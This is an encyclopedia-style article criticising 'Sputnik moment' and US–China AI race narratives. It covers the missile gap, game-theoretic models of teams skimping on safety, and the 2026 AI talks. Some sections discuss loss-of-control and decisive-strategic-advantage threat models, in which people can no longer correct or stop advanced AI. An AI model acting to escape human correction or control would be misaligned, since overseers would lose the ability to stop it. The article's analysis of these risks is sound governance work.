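# Criticism of the "Sputnik moment" and AI race narratives

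## Sputnik, the missile gap and how the comparison reached AI

A "Sputnik moment" is an event that people take as proof that a rival has pulled ahead and that a national effort must follow. The name comes from Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Politicians, investors and journalists now apply the phrase to artificial intelligence, usually when a Chinese company releases a strong model, and often claim that the United States and China are in a race. Some scholars of AI safety and governance object that this talk weakens safety rules and makes cooperation harder. Others think it misdescribes what China is doing. Defenders reply that the rivalry is real and that urgency is useful. Much of the dispute goes back to the four years after Sputnik, when many Americans came to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

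### The satellite

The launch did not surprise the American government. Ryan and Keeley (2017) reviewed the warnings in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, published in the CIA's own journal. In December 1955 the American intelligence agencies agreed in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. By March 1957 they thought it could happen before the end of that year. The launch also did not prove that only the Soviets could orbit a satellite. President Eisenhower had chosen the Navy's Vanguard project, which put science ahead of speed, over a proposal from the Army, which planned to use an existing rocket and promised to be ready a year sooner.

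According to NASA's history of the period, Donald Quarles of the Defense Department remarked on 8 October that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn. Sputnik had crossed other countries' borders without drawing a diplomatic protest, which helped establish the right to fly the reconnaissance satellites Eisenhower wanted.

When Eisenhower calmly told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air", many concluded that he was out of touch. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon", a missile able to carry hydrogen bombs between continents. Russell was roughly right about the technology. The Soviet Union had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that August, but the test did not show how many missiles it had built.

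How far the alarm spread beyond Washington is less clear. Ryan and Keeley write that Americans panicked, but polls in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958) suggest otherwise. In one sample, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. Donald Michael, the social psychologist who presented the figures, thought that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials mistook the volume of news coverage for public feeling.

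### The missile gap

The missile gap was the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, many more long-range missiles than the United States. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the affair, reprints an internal agency history and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, which together let readers follow the missile numbers.

In November 1957 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Air Force analysts had previously predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because they thought an attack on the United States would need that many. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers of planes leaving the Moscow factory and worked out that it was building them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, which discredited the bomber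 forecast. According to Kaplan, the Air Force then kept the figure of 500 but applied it to ICBMs instead of bombers.

The evidence for the missiles was no better. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the agency was missing or suppressing others, but a search found none. Lanphier himself estimated that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was fit for use, so either the other tests were hidden or the forecast was wrong. CIA officials slowly came to accept that the forecast was wrong.

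In August 1958, Senator John F. Kennedy told colleagues that the Soviets would have "several times as many" missiles during a dangerous period from 1960 to 1964, and that this might open "a new shortcut to world domination" (Kennedy 1958, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears when he bluffed in February 1959 that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs.

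The agencies lowered their next full forecast, in February 1960, but still expected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. Six months later they could not agree on a single figure. For mid-1963 the Air Force expected 700 missiles, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. All three forecasts turned out to be too high. Each service had money at stake, because a large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate with funding that would otherwise go to the Army and Navy.

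Kennedy, by now the Democratic candidate for president, made the gap a theme of the 1960 campaign. In *Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention* (1960), he said the Soviets would soon be "outproducing us two or three to one" in missiles. Sources disagree on whether he knew this was wrong. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, accuses him of lying in February 1961, when as president he said it was too early to judge whether a gap existed. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, confirms that Allen Dulles, the CIA director, briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July 1960, but adds that nobody could yet rule out launchers in unphotographed parts of Siberia. Day's reading fits the documents better, because nine days after that briefing the CIA was still forecasting 400 Soviet missiles for mid-1963.

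Better photography ended the argument over the missile gap. U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights stopped when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the ICBM program hardly existed. New satellite pictures that summer showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites.

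On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a revised estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. It put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The other agencies thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

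| Soviet ICBM launchers | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (as of September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The agencies' estimate for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times the actual figure, and the United States was already ahead. According to the publisher's summary of Preble (2004), *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, Kennedy won two increases within months of taking office that together raised the defense budget by more than 15 percent, and his administration perpetuated the myth of a missile gap to justify the build-up.

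Still, the Soviet threat was real. The September 1961 estimate included 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. The ICBMs came later, and a subsequent estimate from the Office of the Historian put 205 to 235 launchers in place by mid-1964. American analysts had correctly identified the weapon the Soviets wanted but were badly wrong about how many there would be and how soon.

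### The race against a German bomb

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, from 2022, pairs the missile gap with the earlier race to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany and treats both as "mistaken sprints". Many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. On the missile gap, the article repeats Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets exactly four ICBMs, but that figure comes from a later count.

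The American atomic bomb project was racing a competitor that had largely dropped out. In 1944 it took 0.4 percent of the country's economic output. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also says that the project sped up the Soviet bomb, because Soviet spies could steal its results, but accepts that the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew. This criticism is weaker than the one against the missile forecasters, who had contrary evidence for years and explained it away. It supports the view that a country should keep checking on its rival after a race has begun.

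The German case also shows why a *race narrative* should be distinguished from an *actual race*. In the AI debate, a race narrative is the claim that countries are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the winner gains a great deal, whether or not they are competing. An actual race requires two or more parties to speed up because each fears the other will get there first. Americans in 1942 believed they were in a race with Germany, but they were the only side racing for most of the war.

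### How the comparison came to AI

In AI, the Sputnik comparison at first referred to a shock to China. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The following year two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the match had been a kind of Sputnik moment for China. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. American commentators soon described the plan as a Sputnik moment for the United States.

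The phrase reached a much larger audience in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems, reportedly at a far lower cost. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, made the same comparison within days. Shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies rely on, fell by about 17 percent in one day.

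Similar alarms have recurred regularly since then. In November 2025, The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that beat leading American models on some tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. Several prominent voices on social media called it an "AI Sputnik moment", according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026). By then, reporters were more inclined to compare it to DeepSeek than to Sputnik, as Gordon (2026) did in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. The Nasdaq share index fell 1.4 percent that Friday, though the sell-off had already begun, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

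People disagree about what the winner of such a race would gain. Some mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people. Others mean superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks. In the most dramatic version of the narrative, whoever arrives first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Kennedy's phrase "shortcut to world domination" expressed much the same idea about rockets.

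### How well the comparison fits

With Sputnik, the Soviets did something no other country had done. R1 and K3 were not firsts in that sense. The headline on *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, described K3 as "just as good and half the price". That matters a great deal to American companies and their shareholders, but it is evidence that a rival has caught up, at least on the tests available in the first days. A Sputnik moment in the strict sense requires a rival that has pulled ahead.

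Moonshot's and DeepSeek's claims about their models are also easier to check than Khrushchev's claims about missiles. Khrushchev could bluff because Americans could not see the places where the missiles were supposed to be. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model has learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and test the company's claims. An exaggeration about a released model should therefore last weeks, whereas the missile gap lasted years. But people can still become alarmed before anyone has checked. When Moonshot launched K3, it was promising the weights for 27 July, and markets had reacted by the day after the launch. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published on launch day, warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably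 the model did real work.

This openness does not extend to models that laboratories have trained but not released, or to what governments intend to do with them. In these areas, the situation is closer to that of 1958. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that progress in AI is relatively easy to fake, and that faked progress could lead other countries to spend heavily pursuing abilities nobody has. Intelligence from Penkovskiy and the Corona cameras could settle the missile question because the answer depended on counting launchers, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for an unreleased model.

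The missile gap of 1960 was exaggerated, but that does not mean today's gap is. Critics chose the missile gap and the German bomb as examples because those fears proved wrong, but in the same period Americans also underestimated a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than Americans had expected. Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, refused for years afterward to believe that the test had happened. Kaplan gives this as one reason so few people in 1960 took seriously the Navy's low estimate of Soviet missiles, which was closer to the truth than the CIA's or the Air Force's.

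## The argument that race talk is itself dangerous

The missile gap counts against race talk only when the talk overstates a rival's strength. A second criticism, that calling AI a race makes governments and developers hurry and take less care, applies even if the rival is as strong as people fear. An early version appears in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). The two Cambridge researchers wrote the paper in November 2017, four months after China published its plan to lead the world in AI, and it shared the best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics.

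Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rivalry was real. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and governments, including China's, were announcing that they meant to lead. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw risks in the race narrative as well as in an actual race. These included developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

Winning an AI race also carries risks. The AI Now Institute, a research organization, quotes Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "winner takes all mentality" in its criticism of AI nationalism, the belief that whoever leads in AI will dominate economically and militarily. In *AGI*, slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed concentration of power among the features of current AI races, but also acknowledged that competition can drive innovation.

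Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered how researchers should respond, and briefly explored other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage collaboration. Later critics took up the idea. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, wanted people to stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups and to treat safe AI as a joint global project. *Against the new space race* objects that the space-race comparison treats technology as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss, and pushes governments to regulate less. These alternatives are harder to adopt than to propose, because governments with real conflicts of interest will still have them after changing how they talk about AI.

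### From talk to haste

A race narrative can do harm even when nobody is racing. Suppose that no Chinese laboratory is trying to beat the Americans to AGI. An American official who believes otherwise may still drop a testing rule because it delays developers by a month, and a company may still release a model before its safety staff have finished their work on it. Chinese officials then see the rule disappear and American spending rise. They cannot tell whether the Americans want protection or dominance, so they speed up too, and the mistaken belief leads to a real race.

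International relations scholars call the second half of this story a *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself frighten another into doing the same, and both end up less safe. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive or stupid. The think tank CNAS (2019) made a version of the argument that does not depend on superintelligence. It dismissed fears of a robot uprising and said the danger was that countries would rush to deploy unsafe systems because they thought they were in a race.

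How much harm race talk can do depends on what each side wants. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They reject this case, arguing that its supporters may overestimate the gains from racing and that they overlook how racing makes the rival more likely to race. They conclude that even a country looking only to its own interests should hold back. In a true prisoner's dilemma, softer language would change little, because each side would race regardless. But if each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, its choice depends on what it believes about the other, so a false alarm can start a race that neither wanted.

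### A model of skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition leads to carelessness. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

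A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is high, a team gains little by taking more risks. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

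Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. But it also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.5 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team reasons the same way. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less, and further cuts stop being worthwhile at *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. In this case, *s* is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Each team still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 25 percent.

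With *e* = 0.5, the first cut would have gained only 0.33 points, and both teams would have stayed at complete safety. The table shows the risk of disaster the formulas give for other cases, all with μ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
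| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity always increases the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take big risks in that situation and a weak team is unlikely to come first out of five.

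Surprisingly, the last two columns show that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When everyone's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, but its safety is limited to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 runs an 80 percent risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

This complicates the lesson of the missile gap, when better intelligence calmed Americans by showing that their rival was far behind. The model also predicts more caution when the leader learns that its rival is far behind. But with two teams at full enmity and μ = 1.5, the lead is wide enough for knowledge to make the leader safer than ignorance only one time in four. Otherwise, the leader learns that its rival is close and takes more risks. Good intelligence about Chinese AI would therefore calm Americans only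 if the gap is wide, and the releases from DeepSeek and Moonshot suggest that it is narrow, at least for published models.

The model's teams either know nothing or know the exact truth, so it cannot represent the error of 1960, when one side was confident and wrong. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, although some of it makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Finally, it takes enmity, *e*, as given. Race talk could raise *e* by persuading people that a rival's success would be a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues show how much damage this would do, but not that race talk has this effect. They suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and they point out that secrecy, which lowers risk in some cases the model covers, makes such agreements harder to reach.

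### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung restated the dangers for a time when AGI looks much closer, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a rival may overtake the country that started the race, that the race may lead to war, and that people may lose control of what they build.

At most one side can win an AI race, and the United States could be overtaken. This should trouble even readers who care only about American power, because a country that provokes a race also provokes its rival to try harder.

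A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and they might even delegate nuclear decisions to AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. Two governments could also each believe that they were ahead and would win a fight. If one feared that the other was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it might attack first.

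Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons why a country might not attack a rival's AI program. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and an attack might fail to destroy the program. Still, they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that the two countries might fight anyway over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

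*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Here Rendall and colleagues rely on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would shorten the time to solve the alignment problem, draw money and people away from it, and make both sides more secretive. Even if most developers were careful, the least careful one could decide the outcome for everyone.

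Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. This is the case of full enmity, or enmity of 1, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyze enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to losing. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and his co-authors recall, expresses that preference.

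These risks come from an actual race, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that one is fully under way. To them, China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and Washington's decision to allow some of Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China suggests that the United States has not raced consistently either. They worry that the narrative could provoke Beijing into racing. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast about Chinese decisions, and they offer no case in which American talk about AI has already caused such a decision.

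The proposed remedy comes from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other's weapons to go off by accident. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to alignment. No government benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this, even if they agree on nothing else.

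### Whether the words matter

The missile gap is strong evidence that belief in a race can change policy even when the supposed lead doesn't exist. The evidence for AI is weaker. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. The organizers often saw serious safety efforts fail near the end of the game because a country that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in its dominance and values. Players usually portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either country.

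The games support the claim that fear of a decisive advantage can undo good safety work. They do not isolate the effect of race talk, because the players are already in a race when they make these choices. Players also risk nothing by starting a war, so they may be more willing to start one than a real government would be.

Reactions in China also show how hard it is to separate the effects of race talk from those of policy. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in the AI race. Both sides therefore use race language. But these commentators said American curbs would push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. Export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, would probably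 provoke that response whatever speeches came with them. The race narrative may still contribute by making such controls easier to justify in the United States.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Race talk did not prevent cooperation altogether. The US and Chinese governments talked repeatedly in 2026. After Trump visited China in May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the countries would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). It would be the first of Trump's presidency, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted in July, and it was to cover both the dangers of frontier models and the tensions from competing over them.

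Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September. By the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two sides agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the exchange the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts in the article thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

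The leaders met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had nevertheless agreed on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then spoke of "major" actions and operations, a much narrower promise. More than a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

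Even so, an agreement to keep people in charge of major attacks addresses one of the routes to war that Rendall and colleagues describe, and one government could use an incident channel to tell the other that an alarming event was an accident. Both are useful in a security dilemma, where much of the danger comes from misreading the other side.

Neither government agreed to slow down. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users can rent in overseas data centers. Nothing announced in September or November requires a developer in either country to test a model for longer or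 delay a release. In the theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes from developers skimping on such precautions to move faster.

The talks therefore show that race rhetoric does not make cooperation impossible. They don't show whether it makes cooperation harder, because nobody knows what Trump and Xi would have agreed to without it. Rivalry may even have helped, since governments have more reason to set up a crisis channel with a competitor they fear than with one they ignore. A stricter test would be an agreement that slowed AI development in both countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

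## The argument that the US–China race is largely a story told in America

Talk of an AI race could do harm even if it described China accurately. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who treated the rivalry as real in 2018, now thinks an important part of that description is wrong. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper from May 2025, he argued that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and then to lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this line. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer passage, in which he writes that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

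The claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, accept that the two countries will compete in AI for now, as they do elsewhere, and deny only that China is racing to AGI. The argument still combines a claim about who promotes the story in America with a claim about what China is doing, and each needs its own evidence. Lobbyists could be exaggerating for profit even if China really were racing, and American officials could sincerely fear a race that China had never entered.

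### Who used the story, and for what

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies and investors used the race narrative between 2017 and 2025. A companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, presents much of the evidence, including congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, company submissions and interviews with China specialists.

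One of the earliest cases dates from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no sign of such a project.

In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), his notes for the hearing also included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

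The argument later appeared in debates over AI safety. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare reported that the following year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

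In March 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent the White House a submission that mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal. The proposals include building data centers faster, using more AI in government and loosening copyright rules for training data. Having a close rival might justify building power plants quickly, but it less obviously justifies settling a copyright dispute in OpenAI's favor.

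Under President Biden, the supposed goal of the race shifted to AGI, which many officials came to think might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 narrowed into a worry about China. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales of advanced chips, hoping to slow Chinese progress.

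Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, redefined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On that view, selling chips to China can count as winning. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, persuaded Trump in 2025 to allow sales of the H20 chip by arguing that America benefits when China depends on American designs. The race narrative was used to justify first withholding chips and then selling some of them, so it is of little help in choosing between those policies.

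Different companies gained at each stage. Palantir, which sells data and AI systems to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Nvidia regained some of its Chinese sales. AI developers benefited when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, but R1 was released the same day, so it can hardly have been the reason for the decision.

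### Interest is not proof of error

The lobbying record shows that companies profited from the race narrative, but that does not make the narrative false, since people with a financial interest in a claim are sometimes right. In 1960, the American Army and Navy had a financial interest in a low estimate of Soviet missile numbers, and their forecast was still the most accurate.

The critics also have connections. Transformer, which Hashim edits, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded two of the research organizations that, according to the article, shaped Biden's policy on China. These ties are another reason to judge the story by what China does, though they don't discredit the article either.

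American anxiety about China did not come from companies alone. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Senator Chris Coons's concern that China was insisting on AI that reinforced Communist Party values. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes a 2026 hearing on chip smuggling at which the chairman of the House committee on China called a "decisive lead" in the AI race essential. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article in *Big Data & Society*, traces the rhetoric to much older Western fears of being overrun or controlled by China. If that history is right, lobbyists succeeded partly because their audience was already inclined to believe them.

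By September 2026, Trump was using the race argument against some of the companies that had promoted it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted to slow AI development, and leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump refused, treating leadership in AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Commercial interest may explain how the narrative spread, but not why Trump refused.

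Belief in a race has not ruled out every safety measure. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026) described it as a sharp change of course in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Less than a year earlier, the Action Plan had opened with the statement that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance".

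### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether loosening rules would help a country win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. The "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for this policy, rests on the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could, so a country should win first and regulate later. The policy makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hastily built systems take away.

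Abiri's best evidence is how quickly the American lead has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, the top American model led the top Chinese model by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Published research, falling costs and researchers who change employers help a follower catch up.

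Abiri shows that individual advantages fade quickly, but not that the lead disappears. A leader that keeps making new advances can stay seven months ahead for years, even if a rival copies each one within months. How much a permanent lead of a few months matters depends on what a country could do with it.

Abiri's view of how rules affect competitiveness relies partly on experience with environmental standards, which often did little damage and sometimes encouraged innovation, but AI might be different. If the 30-day assessment in Trump's order delayed every American release by a full month, it would use up a third of a three-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month lead. The company could still use the unreleased model to develop the next one, so the public gap would shrink by more than the real one. A rule that stopped training for a month would reduce the real lead more.

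Finally, Abiri argues that when both countries reason this way, each drops safeguards to get ahead, but neither gains much advantage, and both face more cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and AI that nobody can control. The two equal teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model end up in much the same position.

Abiri finds a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to obtain licenses in advance. The final rules dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Because Chinese officials deliberate in private, Abiri infers their motives from public statements and successive drafts, and admits that the evidence is circumstantial. If the inference is right, Chinese officials also face some pressure to regulate lightly.

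### What China appears to want

China's main plan for using AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an aging population. An article by the country's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison does not imply a race, since people do not usually expect the first country to have electricity to dominate the world.

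The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This wording doesn't commit China to any particular path, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is a less dramatic idea.

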